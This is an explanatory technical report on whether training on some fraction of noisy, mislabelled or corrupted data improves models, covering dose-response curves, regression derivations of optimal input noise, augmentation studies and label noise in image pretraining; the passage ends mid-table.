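# Is there an optimal fraction of noisy or corrupted examples in training data?

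## Kinds of noise and shapes of curve

Any large training dataset contains bad examples, such as mislabeled photographs, captions that belong to another picture, scrambled web pages, insults, and wrong answers to math problems. Researchers call these noise or corruption. Developers mostly try to remove them, though some add them on purpose. The question is whether training on some fraction of noise produces a better model than training on none, and especially a more robust and safer one.

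Published experiments seem to disagree. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, found that toxic forum posts in the training text made a language model easier to detoxify afterwards, with the best result near 10%. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, found that unsafe pictures made an image generator less safe at every dose they tested. To compare the two fairly, we need terms for what is wrong with the data, how much of it there is, what it replaced, and which outcome is being measured.

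### What can be wrong with an example

Noise here means training data that is wrong, degraded or undesirable by some standard. Each use of the term needs to specify that standard, because these faults differ a lot.

Sometimes only the input is corrupted. In *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs*, Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) replaced pixels in images of handwritten digits with random grey values but kept the labels, so a speckled 7 was still labelled "7". Developers often do something similar when they use data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the inputs, such as cropped or distorted images, with the labels unchanged. This works when the alteration preserves whatever the label depends on. For example, deleting a few words from a document rarely changes its topic, as van der Maaten, Chen and colleagues (2014)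 note in *Marginalizing Corrupted Features*.

Label noise is the reverse case, where the input is correct but the target is wrong. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across ten widely used test sets, and about 6% in the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Such errors are seldom random. For example, a tiger is more likely to be mislabelled "cheetah" than "CD player". Caption noise is the same problem with a sentence instead of a label. In Conceptual Captions, a set of image-text pairs from the web, *ReCon* (2025) puts the share of mismatched or weakly matched pairs at about 3% to 20%. Raw web pairs also include boilerplate descriptions, spam and duplicates, according to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep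 Representation Learning* (2026).

The text itself can also be poor. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, made two kinds of junk text: strings of random letters, and real documents with their words shuffled. Shuffled text keeps some information, since a scrambled sentence about the capital of France still has "France" near "Paris". The survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) groups factual errors, bad grammar and broken formatting together as low quality, which is too broad a category for this report. Random letters are easy for a model to distinguish from prose, but a fluent false paragraph has no such surface sign. Mohri and colleagues identify false text that looks just like good text as the kind that could do harm.

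Another kind of noise is content that someone objects to, however well written it is. It includes insults, violent pictures and some good science. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents on dual-use biology from a language model's training text. Dual-use biology is knowledge that serves medicine but could also help someone build a weapon.

Finally, some training works by scoring the model's own attempts, and the score can be wrong. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trace this reward noise to an incorrect reference answer or a faulty program for comparing answers. They simulated an incorrect reference by assigning a mathematics problem a random whole number between 1 and 1,000 as its answer. They simulated a faulty program with one that rewarded any response with an answer in a box, whatever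 the box contained.

For safety, it helps to distinguish false material from material that is accurate but undesirable. In false material, random errors partly cancel over many examples because they contradict one another, but consistent errors don't cancel. Peng and Jin (2025) showed this in *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* by training image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with half of the labels wrong. Test accuracy was 85.4% when the wrong labels were random and 40.7% when every wrong label was the next class in the list.

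Accurate documents about a dangerous virus also agree with one another, so there is no reason to expect their effects to cancel out. An annotator can correct a false label, but a developer can only keep or remove a dangerous recipe that is accurate. Toxic text is harder to classify, since an insult is often neither true nor false. It is closer to the undesirable material because it accurately reflects how some people write.

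### Where in training the noise goes

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. In it, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) over billions of tokens of text, and an image generator learns to produce pictures that fit captions. The usual score for a language model is its cross-entropy loss, the average of −log(the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next), so lower is better. Guessing uniformly over the vocabulary that Mohri and colleagues used gives a loss of about 10.8. Some developers finish pretraining with a shorter phase on selected text. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, trained on 500 billion tokens, then on 50 billion more that included a larger share of instructive and specialised material.

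Post-training is all later training that shapes the model's behaviour. In fine-tuning, the model trains further on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, a rule scores them, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Zhu and Kang study reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program gives a reward of 1 if the final answer matches a stored reference and 0 otherwise. Steering, the method used to get the 10% result, changes a finished model's behaviour without further training by adding a chosen direction to its internal activations as it runs.

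### Dose and response

The dose is the fraction of the training data that is noisy:

p = noisy examples / all examples.

A dose is a share of the training data, so the same number of examples can be a different dose in a different corpus. Friedrich and colleagues put the same 96,000 unsafe images into a corpus of nearly 8 million, where they made up 1.2%, and into one of 1 million, where they made up 9.6%. Equal doses can also be very different amounts of data. Ten per cent of Zhu and Kang's 12,769 mathematics problems is about 1,300 problems, while 10% in Li and colleagues' pretraining text is more than 2 billion tokens. There is little reason to expect the best dose at one stage of training to be the best at another.

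Papers report the amount of noise in several ways. Peng and Jin give the ratio r of incorrect to correct data, which converts to a dose of r/(1 + r), so their "100:100" condition is a dose of 50%. Others vary the intensity of the noise instead. In the digit experiments of Tahmassebpur and colleagues, the horizontal axis shows the chance that any given pixel is replaced. Practically every training image is noisy, and the severity varies.

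The stated dose of noise can also be inaccurate if researchers misjudge which examples are wrong. Earlier researchers trained models on a set of mathematics answers they believed were 100% wrong, and reported that the models learned nearly as well as from correct ones. Zhu and Kang rechecked the set and found that at least 16% of the answers were right.

A dose-response curve plots a measured outcome against the dose, with all else held fixed. The accuracies below, in per cent, are invented to show four shapes.

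| Dose | Monotone harm | Threshold | Saturation | Inverted U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 5% | 88 | 90 | 84 | 92 |
| 10% | 86 | 90 | 81 | 93 |
| 20% | 82 | 85 | 80 | 91 |
| 40% | 74 | 70 | 80 | 83 |

Monotone harm means that increasing the dose never improves the outcome. Zhu and Kang report a curve like this for wrong reference answers, with accuracy loss growing from 1.5% at a 10% dose to 9.8% at a 100% dose.

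By that definition the threshold and saturation columns are also monotone harm, but they have their own names because they call for different decisions. A threshold is a dose below which no effect is detected and above which harm appears, so cleaning a dataset that is already below it brings no measurable gain. Peng and Jin's next-class labels come close to this shape. Accuracy was 94.2% both with no wrong labels and at a dose of 9%, then fell to 91.3% at 23% and 88.0% at 33%, before collapsing at 50%. Under saturation, the first few per cent cause most of the harm, which is roughly how the unsafe-image curve behaves. Halving a large dose then helps very little, and a developer has to get close to zero to see much benefit.

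Only the inverted U has an interior optimum, a best dose that is neither zero nor the largest one tested. *Training a Neural Network in a Low-Resource Setting* (2018) found one by adding increasing numbers of automatically labelled, error-prone words to a fixed set of 2,036 correctly labelled ones, with an extra network layer to model the errors. Performance rose until the noisy words outnumbered the clean ones about five to one, then fell. When the curve plots the rate of a harm, such as the share of toxic replies, the same benefit appears as an upright U.

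The choice of which noise levels to test can hide any of these shapes. An experimenter who tried only 0% and 40% in the last column would see a drop from 90 to 83 and report that noise only does harm.

### Adding noise and swapping it in

An experiment can reach a given dose in two ways. An addition design keeps the clean data fixed and adds noisy data, so the total grows. A replacement design keeps the total fixed and swaps clean examples for noisy ones. If an experiment starts with 100 clean examples, a 20% dose means adding 25 noisy ones (25/125) or replacing 20, which leaves 80 clean. The gap in clean data is wider at 50%, where the addition design has 100 clean examples and 100 noisy ones, while the replacement design has 50 of each.

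To reach a noise fraction of p, a set of n clean examples needs np/(1 − p) noisy additions or np swaps. Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, tested both methods within documents, inserting random tokens between the real ones or overwriting real tokens. At the same noise ratio, insertion made training break down more often. Adding noise can therefore disrupt training more than swapping it in, even though adding it removes no clean data.

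An addition experiment tests whether noisy examples are worth adding to the clean data already available. A developer deciding whether to filter a web crawl faces this question. A replacement experiment keeps the size of the dataset fixed and tests whether noisy examples can substitute for clean ones. If accuracy falls under replacement, the drop combines the effect of the noise with the effect of losing clean data. Gains under addition are also hard to interpret, because more data usually means more training.

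Peng and Jin ran both comparisons on the full ImageNet. In their main experiment, each label had a 50% chance of being wrong whenever its image came up, and they doubled training from 300 passes over the data to 600 so that the classifier saw as many correct labels as before. Accuracy rose from 73.8% to 74.8%. With the same noise but the original training budget, it fell to 71.1%. They attribute the gain to the additional computation.

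The choice of baseline matters as much in image generation. *How much is a noisy image worth?* (2024) reports FID, a measure of the statistical distance between generated and real images, where lower is better. A model trained on a clean 10% of ImageNet scored 10.57. Adding the other 90% with visual noise, and using a training method designed for such images, lowered the score to 1.68. That is a large improvement over training on the clean tenth alone, but using noisy images in place of clean ones only kept the model near the state of the art.

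In a mixed case, *Image recognition from raw labels collected without annotators* (Yilmaz and Heckel, 2019) replaced clean CIFAR-10 images with images from a web collection in which about half of the labels were wrong. Replacing each clean image with one web image lowered accuracy, but replacing it with ten raised accuracy. If 50 of 100 clean images are replaced one for one, about 75 labels are correct and 25% are wrong. If those 50 are replaced ten for one, about 300 labels are correct, four times as many, and 45% are wrong. The noisier dataset gave the better classifier because it had more correct labels, so the result is not evidence that wrong labels help.

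The two experiments at the start differ on this point too. Li and colleagues kept the amount of clean text constant and added toxic posts to it. Friedrich and colleagues also enlarged their corpus to reach the higher doses, but they trained every model for the same 100,000 steps, so the extra unsafe pictures reduced how often the model saw safe ones. At the highest dose, this reduction was a little under a tenth, probably too little to account for much of the harm.

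### Best for what

The optimal dose of noise depends on the outcome being measured. In their digit experiments, Tahmassebpur and colleagues measured the same networks' accuracy on clean and corrupted images. Accuracy on clean images was highest after clean training, while accuracy on corrupted images was highest when the corruption in training was about as intense as in the test.

Van der Maaten and colleagues distinguish two aims of corrupting training inputs. The first is to prepare a model for damaged inputs in use, such as readings from a failing sensor, and in that case the training corruption should resemble the expected damage. The second is to improve performance on ordinary clean inputs by preventing overfitting, in which a model learns chance patterns in its training set. For the second aim, they require the average prediction over corrupted copies of an input to equal the prediction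 for the original, E[h(x̃)] = h(x), where x̃ is a corrupted copy of x and h is the model's prediction function.

Label noise can also harm one outcome of a training run while hardly affecting another. Peng and Jin trained image generators on CIFAR-10 to draw a requested class. With half of the labels wrong, image quality barely changed (FID rose from 3.49 to 3.62), but the share of images that matched the requested class fell from 94% to 41%.

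Safety has the same problem, and the best dose also depends on when safety is measured. Before any detoxification, Li and colleagues' model became more toxic as the dose of forum posts rose to 20%, so its best dose was zero. The 10% optimum appeared only after steering. A company that serves a model from its own computers can apply the steering, so it may reasonably care about the 10% optimum. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't count on the steering staying in place because, as O'Brien and colleagues stress, anyone who downloads the weights can modify the model. That developer needs to measure safety after someone else has fine-tuned the model, and the best dose for that may be different.

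## Noise and augmentation applied to inputs

In linear regression, a short calculation shows that the best amount of noise to add to the inputs is above zero and shrinks as the dataset grows, while the best amount to add to the targets is zero. In experiments with image classifiers and robots, some input noise also helps, but the results conflict on whether the best amount rises or falls with dataset size.

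### The optimum in linear regression

Suppose each example has a vector x of d input features and a target y = β·x + ε. Here β holds the true coefficients and ε is random error with variance σ². A model estimates coefficients w from n examples by minimising the average squared error. Now add fresh Gaussian noise ξ to the inputs every time the model sees an example, with mean zero and variance λ on each feature. On average over the noise, the squared error for one example is

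E[(y − w·(x + ξ))²] = (y − w·x)² + λ|w|².

The cross term disappears because the noise has mean zero. The extra term, called a ridge penalty, penalises large coefficients. As van der Maaten and colleagues point out, the noise needn't be Gaussian. Any noise gives a ridge penalty if its mean is zero and its variance doesn't depend on the data.

The penalty helps because a model fitted to few examples also fits their random errors. The calculation is simplest when the features are orthogonal (uncorrelated with one another in the training data) and each has variance 1. Without input noise, w then misses β by a random amount whose expected squared length is V = dσ²/n. The penalty divides every coefficient by 1 + λ. This reduces the random part of the error to V/(1 + λ)², but it also makes the coefficients too small, which adds λ²B/(1 + λ)², where B is the squared length of β. On new, clean inputs,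 the expected squared error beyond the unavoidable σ² is therefore

error = (λ²B + V)/(1 + λ)².

The slope of this curve is 2(λB − V)/(1 + λ)³, which is negative when λ is below V/B and positive when it is above. The best noise variance is

λ* = V/B = dσ²/(nB).

More features and noisier targets raise the optimum, while more examples lower it. The table gives the error for 50 features with σ² = 1 and B = 1.

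| Noise variance λ | Error, 100 examples | Error, 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.050 |
| 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.048 |
| 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.072 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

With 100 examples, V is 0.5, and the best noise variance, also 0.5, cuts the error by a third. Noise of variance 2 has no benefit, and stronger noise makes the model worse than no noise. With 1,000 examples, the best variance falls to 0.05, which cuts the error by only about 5%. A developer who tuned the noise on 100 examples and kept the same variance for 1,000 would raise the error from 0.05 to 0.13.

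### Fraction and intensity

In that example, every training input was noisy. If only a fraction q of the examples gets noise, and the noise has variance s², the average penalty is

λ = q·s².

The best fraction of noisy examples therefore falls as the noise gets stronger. With 100 examples the target is λ = 0.5, so the best fraction is 50% when s² = 1 and 10% when s² = 5.

Intensity also changes the shape of the dose-response curve. When s² = 0.5, the model keeps improving until every example is noisy. When s² = 5, it improves up to a dose of 10%, but its error returns to the noise-free level at 40% and reaches 0.71 at 100%. Experiments at these two intensities would therefore lead to opposite conclusions about heavy doses. Raising the intensity to lower the dose has a practical limit, because the formula describes an average. With s² = 50, the best dose would be 1%, which is a single example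 out of 100, and one example's noise doesn't average out.

Noise on the targets has no such benefit. If a developer adds zero-mean noise of variance τ² to y, the averaged squared error rises by τ², a constant that doesn't involve w, so the noise doesn't penalize large coefficients or counteract overfitting. A corrupted target also normally stays the same throughout training, so its error doesn't average out over repeated passes, and the noise raises σ² and hence V.

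For example, putting noise of variance 2 on half of the targets raises the average σ² from 1 to 2 and V from 0.5 to 1. Without input noise, the error doubles from 0.5 to 1. With the best possible λ, the error is still 0.5, compared with 0.33 for clean targets. The best amount of target noise in this model is therefore zero. This result doesn't cover wrong class labels in deep networks, because those errors don't average to zero.

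### From linear models to networks and real data

Neural networks aren't linear, but a similar result holds when the noise is small. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, expanded a network's output around the clean input and averaged over the noise. Training with noise then amounts to training without it and adding a penalty proportional to

noise variance × average of Σ(∂output/∂input)².

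This penalises a network whose output changes sharply when its input changes slightly. In a linear model, those derivatives are the coefficients, so the penalty reduces to the ridge penalty. Bishop's result assumes a large dataset and noise weak enough that the higher-order terms of the expansion don't matter, so it has little bearing on severe distortions, such as cropping away most of a picture.

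It also assumes that the noise averages out, which takes a lot of training. Reed, Marks and Oh (1992), in *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input*, noted that a network needs many more presentations of the data when the inputs are noisy. When Van der Maaten and colleagues trained a classifier on Amazon book reviews, its error kept falling as they added more corrupted copies of each review. The error was lowest when they replaced the copies with the exact average over infinitely many corrupted copies.

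In their experiments on real data, an intermediate noise level also worked best. In one, they trained a classifier to judge from word counts whether a product review was positive or negative. During training they deleted each word feature with probability q and scaled up the remaining features to keep the average the same. The best q was around 0.8 or 0.9, and a well-chosen q reduced the error by up to 22%. Above 0.9, the error rose steeply.

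The regression formula suggests why deleting 80% to 90% of the words could work. For features with equal variance, deletion acts like a ridge penalty of q/(1 − q), so these rates correspond to a λ between 4 and 9. Each classifier had 20,000 word features and only about 2,000 training reviews, which makes V large. A second experiment, on recognising boundaries between regions of DNA, had 480 features and 3,190 examples. Its best deletion rate was between 0.15 and 0.4, or a λ of roughly 0.2 to 0.7. The comparison is loose, since words are correlated and the DNA classifier didn't minimise squared error. Van der Maaten and colleagues explain the result for reviews differently. They say few words carry any sentiment, so heavy deletion stops the classifier from relying on the irrelevant ones.

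The DNA experiment also compared two kinds of corruption on the same data. Deleting letters of the sequence cut the error by about 15%. Replacing letters at random, to imitate sequencing errors, gave no improvement at any rate tested. The paper's explanation is that the imitation was too crude, since real machines confuse some letters more often than others. Replacing a letter also introduces false evidence, rather than just removing evidence as deletion does.

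### Matching the damage expected in use

All of these optima are for clean test inputs. If the inputs in use are noisy too, with variance t on each feature, the regression calculation gives a new optimum:

λ* = V/B + t(1 + V/B).

As the dataset grows, V shrinks towards zero and λ* approaches t, so with plenty of data, the best noise for training a model is the noise in the inputs it will receive in use.

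This agrees with the digit experiments of Tahmassebpur and colleagues, where matching the training corruption to the test corruption worked best. They trained small networks, with three hidden layers of 128 units, on all 60,000 training images and drew new noise each time an image came up. They trained at 21 levels of corruption, with 20 repeats of each, and tested at 81 levels.

A developer often doesn't know how damaged the inputs will be. For that case, Tahmassebpur and colleagues averaged accuracy over all test noise levels, from clean images to pure noise, and found that training with about 65% of pixels replaced gave the highest average. That figure depends on treating every noise level as equally likely. For a camera that usually works and occasionally produces a few bad pixels, the best training level would be much lower.

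The networks tolerated such heavy corruption because random pixels cancel out over many images while the shape of a digit doesn't. Even with 75% of the training pixels replaced, networks still classified about 80% to 90% of clean digits correctly. Tahmassebpur and colleagues showed mathematically that, under very heavy corruption, a wide network ends up comparing each test image with the average image of each class. The ratio of signal to noise in its output then scales as

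(1 − p)² × (number of pixels) × (training images per class),

where p is the share of pixels replaced. Halving the surviving share, say from 10% to 5%, therefore requires four times as many images to compensate.

Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, varied both the fraction of noisy images and the intensity of the noise. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on 45,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and replaced a fraction of these with corrupted versions, using nine fractions from 0% to 100%. The corruption was Gaussian noise, blur, or salt-and-pepper noise (which turns random pixels black or white), each at three intensities. They ran each condition ten times and tested every network on clean images and on images that all had the same corruption as in training.

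Including a small share of corrupted images in training greatly improved accuracy on the corrupted tests. With a fifth of the pixels turned black or white, a network trained only on clean images scored about 25%. Training with 10% to 20% noisy images raised this to about 91%. For the strongest blur, the same shares raised accuracy from about 20% to above 80%. Most of the improvement came by the 10% level, and accuracy changed little beyond it.

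Salt-and-pepper noise lowered accuracy on clean images from about 92% to 91% at worst. The two stronger levels of blur lowered it by around 20% when a large fraction of the training images were blurred. Corrupting 10% to 20% of the images gave most of the robustness gain while avoiding that drop.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how common corrupted images are in use. Suppose salt-and-pepper training lowers accuracy by one percentage point on clean images and raises it by 66 points on corrupted ones. Overall accuracy then improves if more than about 1.5% of the images in use are corrupted this way.

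Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues suggest that the noise acts as a regulariser, discouraging overfitting as the ridge penalty does. Their clean-test results don't support this very well, because the loss on clean images generally rose with the dose. It seems more likely that the networks learned to recognise one kind of damage. The fraction-for-intensity exchange from linear regression also doesn't seem to hold here. A linear model has to use the same coefficients for clean and noisy inputs, so every noisy example pulls them further towards a compromise. A deep network can probably learn to handle both, which would explain why a few thousand noisy images were enough. Since each test used the same corruption as the training, the experiment doesn't show whether training on speckled images helps with blurred ones.

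### An example from robotics

In *How (and How Not) to Use Data Augmentation in VLA Post-Training*, Grooten and Vanschoren (2026) used reinforcement learning to post-train vision-language-action models on ten simulated tabletop tasks. These models take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. Grooten and Vanschoren then tested them on 1,662 versions of such tasks, altered in ways the models hadn't trained on, with new lighting, textures, object layouts, camera positions or sensor noise.

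This kind of training uses an actor, which chooses movements, and a critic, which estimates how well an attempt is going. That estimate helps to train the actor. Grooten and Vanschoren blended the critic's camera images with random photographs and varied the photograph's share of the blend. The figures below are success rates, in per cent, for a model called π0.5.

| Share of random photograph | Original tasks | Altered tasks |
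|---|---|---|
| 0 (no augmentation) | 93.2 | 73.9 |
| 0.10 | 96.0 | 77.0 |
| 0.25 | 93.8 | 77.0 |
| 0.50 | 98.0 | 81.7 |
| 0.75 | 94.8 | 80.6 |
| 0.90 | 93.2 | 76.6 |

Scores in the right-hand column rise with blending strength, peak at an even blend, and then fall, but each row comes from a single training run. Grooten and Vanschoren evaluated one trained model twice and got averages only 0.06 points apart, but this doesn't measure how much separate training runs differ. The middle column rises and falls by several points between neighbouring strengths, which suggests that chance affects the results. All five strengths beat no blending on the altered tasks, so the benefit of some blending is fairly well supported, but the evidence that 0.50 is better than 0.75 is weak.

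The placement of the noise mattered far more than its strength. When both the actor and the critic received blended images, success on the altered tasks fell to 0.1%. When only the actor received them, success was 4.3% after 100 rounds of training, when Grooten and Vanschoren stopped the run. They think an actor working from blended images produces too many bad movements, and that the training algorithm then discards too much of each update.

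They also tried shifting the image by a few pixels, and concluded that each augmentation helps most with the changes it resembles. Blending raised π0.5's success under sensor noise by 27.1 points. Shifting raised the success of a second model, GR00T N1.5, under new camera positions by 19.4 points. But shifting helped π0.5 slightly more under sensor noise (13.7 points) than under new camera positions (12.0 points).

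The best augmentation also differed between the models. Blending left GR00T N1.5's average on the altered tasks at 66.0%, while shifting raised it to 76.0%. Using both on π0.5 gave 75.9%, worse than either alone. If two kinds of input noise add up, as in the regression formula, then two amounts that are each near the optimum can exceed it when combined.

### Does more data call for stronger augmentation?

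According to the regression formula, the best noise level falls as the dataset grows. Two older studies of image augmentation reached opposite conclusions about this.

Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2019), in *RandAugment*, applied randomly chosen distortions, such as rotation, shearing and changes in contrast, and used one number to set the magnitude of them all. They trained a large image classifier on subsets of CIFAR-10 and averaged the results over 20 seeds. Across eight training-set sizes, the best magnitude rose as the set grew, even though smaller sets gained more from augmentation (up to 3.0%, compared with 1.5% for larger ones). The best magnitude also rose with the size of the network, which fits the regression formula, where the optimal amount of noise increases with the number of coefficients.

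The finding about dataset size surprised Cubuk and colleagues, who said one would expect small datasets to need the strongest regularisation. They suggested that aggressive distortion leaves too little signal in a small dataset.

Wang, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Do Generated Data Always Help Contrastive Learning?*, found the reverse. In contrastive learning, a network trains on unlabeled images. It learns to give two altered copies of the same image similar internal representations, and to give different images dissimilar ones. The main alteration is random cropping, and a smaller minimum crop makes the augmentation stronger. Wang and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 with generated images and found the best minimum crop for each dataset.

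| Training images | Best minimum crop, as a share of the image |
|---|---|
| Half of CIFAR-10 (25,000) | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-10 (50,000) | 0.08 |
| CIFAR-10 plus 100,000 generated | 0.20 |
| CIFAR-10 plus 1 million generated | 0.30 |

Augmentation that was too strong nearly eliminated the benefit of extra training data. Adding a million generated images raised accuracy from 91.33% to 91.35% with the standard augmentation, and to 93.21% with weaker augmentation.

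The two studies use augmentation for different purposes. In Cubuk and colleagues' experiments, the network learns which pictures belong together from labels, and distortion only adds variety. Contrastive learning has no labels, so the network has to learn which pictures are alike from the altered copies alone. Two photographs of different dogs become linked when a crop of one looks like a crop of the other. Stronger cropping creates more of these links, but it also creates false ones, such as when crops from pictures of a plane and a bird both show only sky.

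Wang and colleagues expressed this as an upper bound on the error:

8a/κ + 16a + (a term for the gap between real and generated images).

Here a is the chance that an altered copy looks like a member of the wrong class, and κ measures how well the images are linked. Stronger augmentation raises both. Adding images raises κ without changing a, because a larger dataset contains more near neighbours, so the best augmentation strength is lower for larger datasets. The same shift appeared in a simulation of two clusters of points, where both quantities could be calculated directly. *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning* (2025) describes how augmentation that is too weak leaves images of the same class isolated from one another, while augmentation that is too strong mixes the classes.

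This explains the contrastive result but not the rise in Cubuk and colleagues' experiments, since the regression formula also predicts a fall. The amount of training may partly explain the rise. Cubuk and colleagues generally trained these networks for 200 passes over the data. If they did the same for the subsets, a network with 1,000 images was trained on 200,000 distorted images, while one with 10,000 was trained on 2 million. The smaller run would then have had fewer distorted images over which to average out strong distortions, the problem Reed and colleagues described in 1992. Wang and colleagues held the number of training steps constant in their main comparisons, so their smaller datasets got more passes. Repeating Cubuk and colleagues' 2019 experiment with equal steps would test this explanation.

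The rise wasn't universal even within *RandAugment*. With 73,000 photographs of house numbers, the best magnitude was 9 for both networks Cubuk and colleagues tried. After they added 531,000 easier photographs, it fell to 5 for the smaller network and 7 for the larger. They tested only four magnitudes, the lowest of which was 5. They also changed another regularisation setting at the same time, so dataset size may not be the cause.

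More recent evidence is also mixed. *Equally Critical* (2025) compared several augmentations at different numbers of images per class. Under its traditional training strategy, cropping was the only one that helped when images were scarce. MixUp and CutMix, which combine pairs of images, helped slightly once each class had more than about 16,000 images. This agrees with the trend in *RandAugment*, though it concerns the type of augmentation more than its strength. Under another training strategy in *Equally Critical*, every augmentation helped at every dataset size.

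Dataset size alone therefore doesn't determine whether to strengthen or weaken augmentation. Cubuk and colleagues concluded that developers should choose the magnitude on the full task, because the best magnitude on a smaller proxy task can be wrong for the full one. The choice needn't be exact. They found that trying a handful of magnitudes was enough, and the regression curve is also fairly flat near its minimum. With 100 examples, any noise variance from 0.25 to 1 keeps the error below 0.38, compared with 0.33 at the optimum.

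Some newer methods adjust the strength of the noise or augmentation during training instead of searching for it beforehand. *Optimizing Data Augmentation through Bayesian Model Selection* (2025) treats the spread of the noise as a parameter to learn along with the model. In a regression with 50 training points, the standard deviation of the noise started at 0.10 and grew to about 0.18. Fixed noise of 0.10 gave a lower test error than no noise, and the learned noise was competitive with the fixed noise.

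*Ctrl-A* (2026) sets the strength of each distortion from the network's current performance. It applies the distortion at several strengths to 1,000 held-out images, fits a curve to the drop in accuracy, and picks the strength that causes a chosen relative drop. As the network becomes more robust, the permitted distortion grows. The developer still has to choose the size of the drop, but that setting may transfer better between tasks than the distortion strength does. The 1,000 images can also come from the test set, but then the final test score is no longer a fully independent check on the chosen strength.

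## Wrong labels and captions in image pretraining

Labelling a photograph of a dog "teapot" teaches a network something false, whereas distorting the photograph leaves its label correct. Experiments on classifiers have mostly found that they get worse as the fraction of wrong labels rises. Two studies of image pretraining found exceptions. In one, classifiers pretrained with 5% to 10% wrong labels transferred slightly better to new tasks but were less robust. In the other, image generators pretrained with up to about 7.5% wrong labels or captions produced better images. In both cases, a method that leaves the labels unchanged gave a larger gain than the wrong labels did.

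### Memorising and averaging

A classifier gives each class a probability, and training reduces the average of −log(probability of the given label) over the examples. A large network can bring this loss close to zero even when some labels are wrong, by memorising which label goes with which image, but this doesn't help it classify new images.

Szczecina, Pellegrino and Fieguth (2025), in *Pre-Train To Gain*, show the usual result. They gave some of the images in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) a random wrong label, then trained ResNet-18 for ten passes over each dataset. The table gives percentage accuracy on correctly labelled test images, averaged over five seeds. For the middle column, they first trained the network on the same images without labels, using contrastive learning.

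| Wrong labels | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, label-free training first | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83.3 | 88.6 | 56.2 |
| 20% | 80.4 | 86.5 | 50.0 |
| 40% | 73.0 | 82.8 | 41.4 |
| 60% | 59.5 | 77.5 | 27.4 |
| 80% | 27.3 | 57.2 | 9.7 |

Even when 80% of the labels were wrong, the correct label was still the most common one in every CIFAR-10 class. About 20% of the dog photographs were labeled "dog", and about 9% had each of the nine wrong labels. A network that averaged over similar photographs could therefore still get most answers right. Label-free training helps because the network learns which photographs are similar before it is trained on any wrong labels. When Szczecina and colleagues increased training on the labels from 10 passes to 100, networks trained from scratch reached a peak and then lost accuracy sharply as they fitted the wrong labels.

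The lowest fraction of random labels in this experiment was 20%, so the results don't show whether 5% would help. Accuracy was 81.1% with a set of human labels of which about 10% were wrong, roughly two points below the clean result.

Small errors in the labels can still act as a regulariser if the network can't memorise them. Label smoothing is the standard way to get this effect. Instead of training the network to give the labelled class a probability of 1, the developer sets the target for each class k to

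q_k = (1 − α) × (1 if k is the label, otherwise 0) + α/C,

where C is the number of classes and α is a small constant such as 0.1. With 1,000 classes and α = 0.1, the target is 0.9001 for the labelled class and 0.0001 for each of the others. Without smoothing, the loss keeps falling as the network becomes more confident, without limit. With smoothing, it is lowest when the network's raw score for the labelled class exceeds the other scores by ln(0.9001/0.0001), or about 9.1. Any greater confidence raises the loss.

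A method called DisturbLabel gets the same effect from actual wrong labels. Each time an image comes up in a batch, the method replaces its label, with probability α, by a class drawn at random from all C. If p_k is the probability that the network gives to class k, the average loss over these draws is

(1 − α) × (−log p_label) + α × (average of −log p_k over all classes),

which is exactly the loss under label smoothing. The two methods are related in the same way as noisy inputs and the ridge penalty in linear regression. The finding that noise on the targets never helps in that regression doesn't carry over, because random class labels move the average target away from certainty.

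The equivalence with smoothing depends on drawing new errors every time. Fixed errors can act like smoothing only until the network memorises them. New errors can also be too frequent. In Peng and Jin's ImageNet experiment, a noise rate of 50% lowered accuracy for the same amount of training.

### Better transfer, worse robustness

Most users of a pretrained image model adapt it to their own task, so they may not care how accurately it predicts the pretraining labels. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Label Noise in Pre-training on Downstream Tasks*, studied how wrong pretraining labels affect performance on those later tasks. In one setup, they pretrained ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, to classify the about 1.3 million photographs in ImageNet-1K into 1,000 classes. In the other, they pretrained it with CLIP, which teaches a model to match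 images with their captions, on the 15 million image-text pairs of YFCC15M.

They corrupted 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% of each dataset by changing class labels at random or swapping captions between image-caption pairs. This is a replacement design, with the same images at every noise level.

In *Learning with Noisy Foundation Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) extended the work to a second architecture, the vision transformer ViT-B/16, and to 27 million pairs. The table gives ImageNet accuracy in per cent. The CLIP models were not trained on ImageNet labels and classified each image by the class name that best matched it.

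| Dose | ResNet-50, labels | ViT-B/16, labels | ResNet-50, CLIP | ViT-B/16, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 79.96 | 78.70 | 32.64 | 45.43 |
| 5% | 79.18 | 78.13 | 30.86 | 44.10 |
| 10% | 78.61 | 77.19 | 29.54 | 43.22 |
| 20% | 76.27 | 74.67 | 27.72 | 40.48 |
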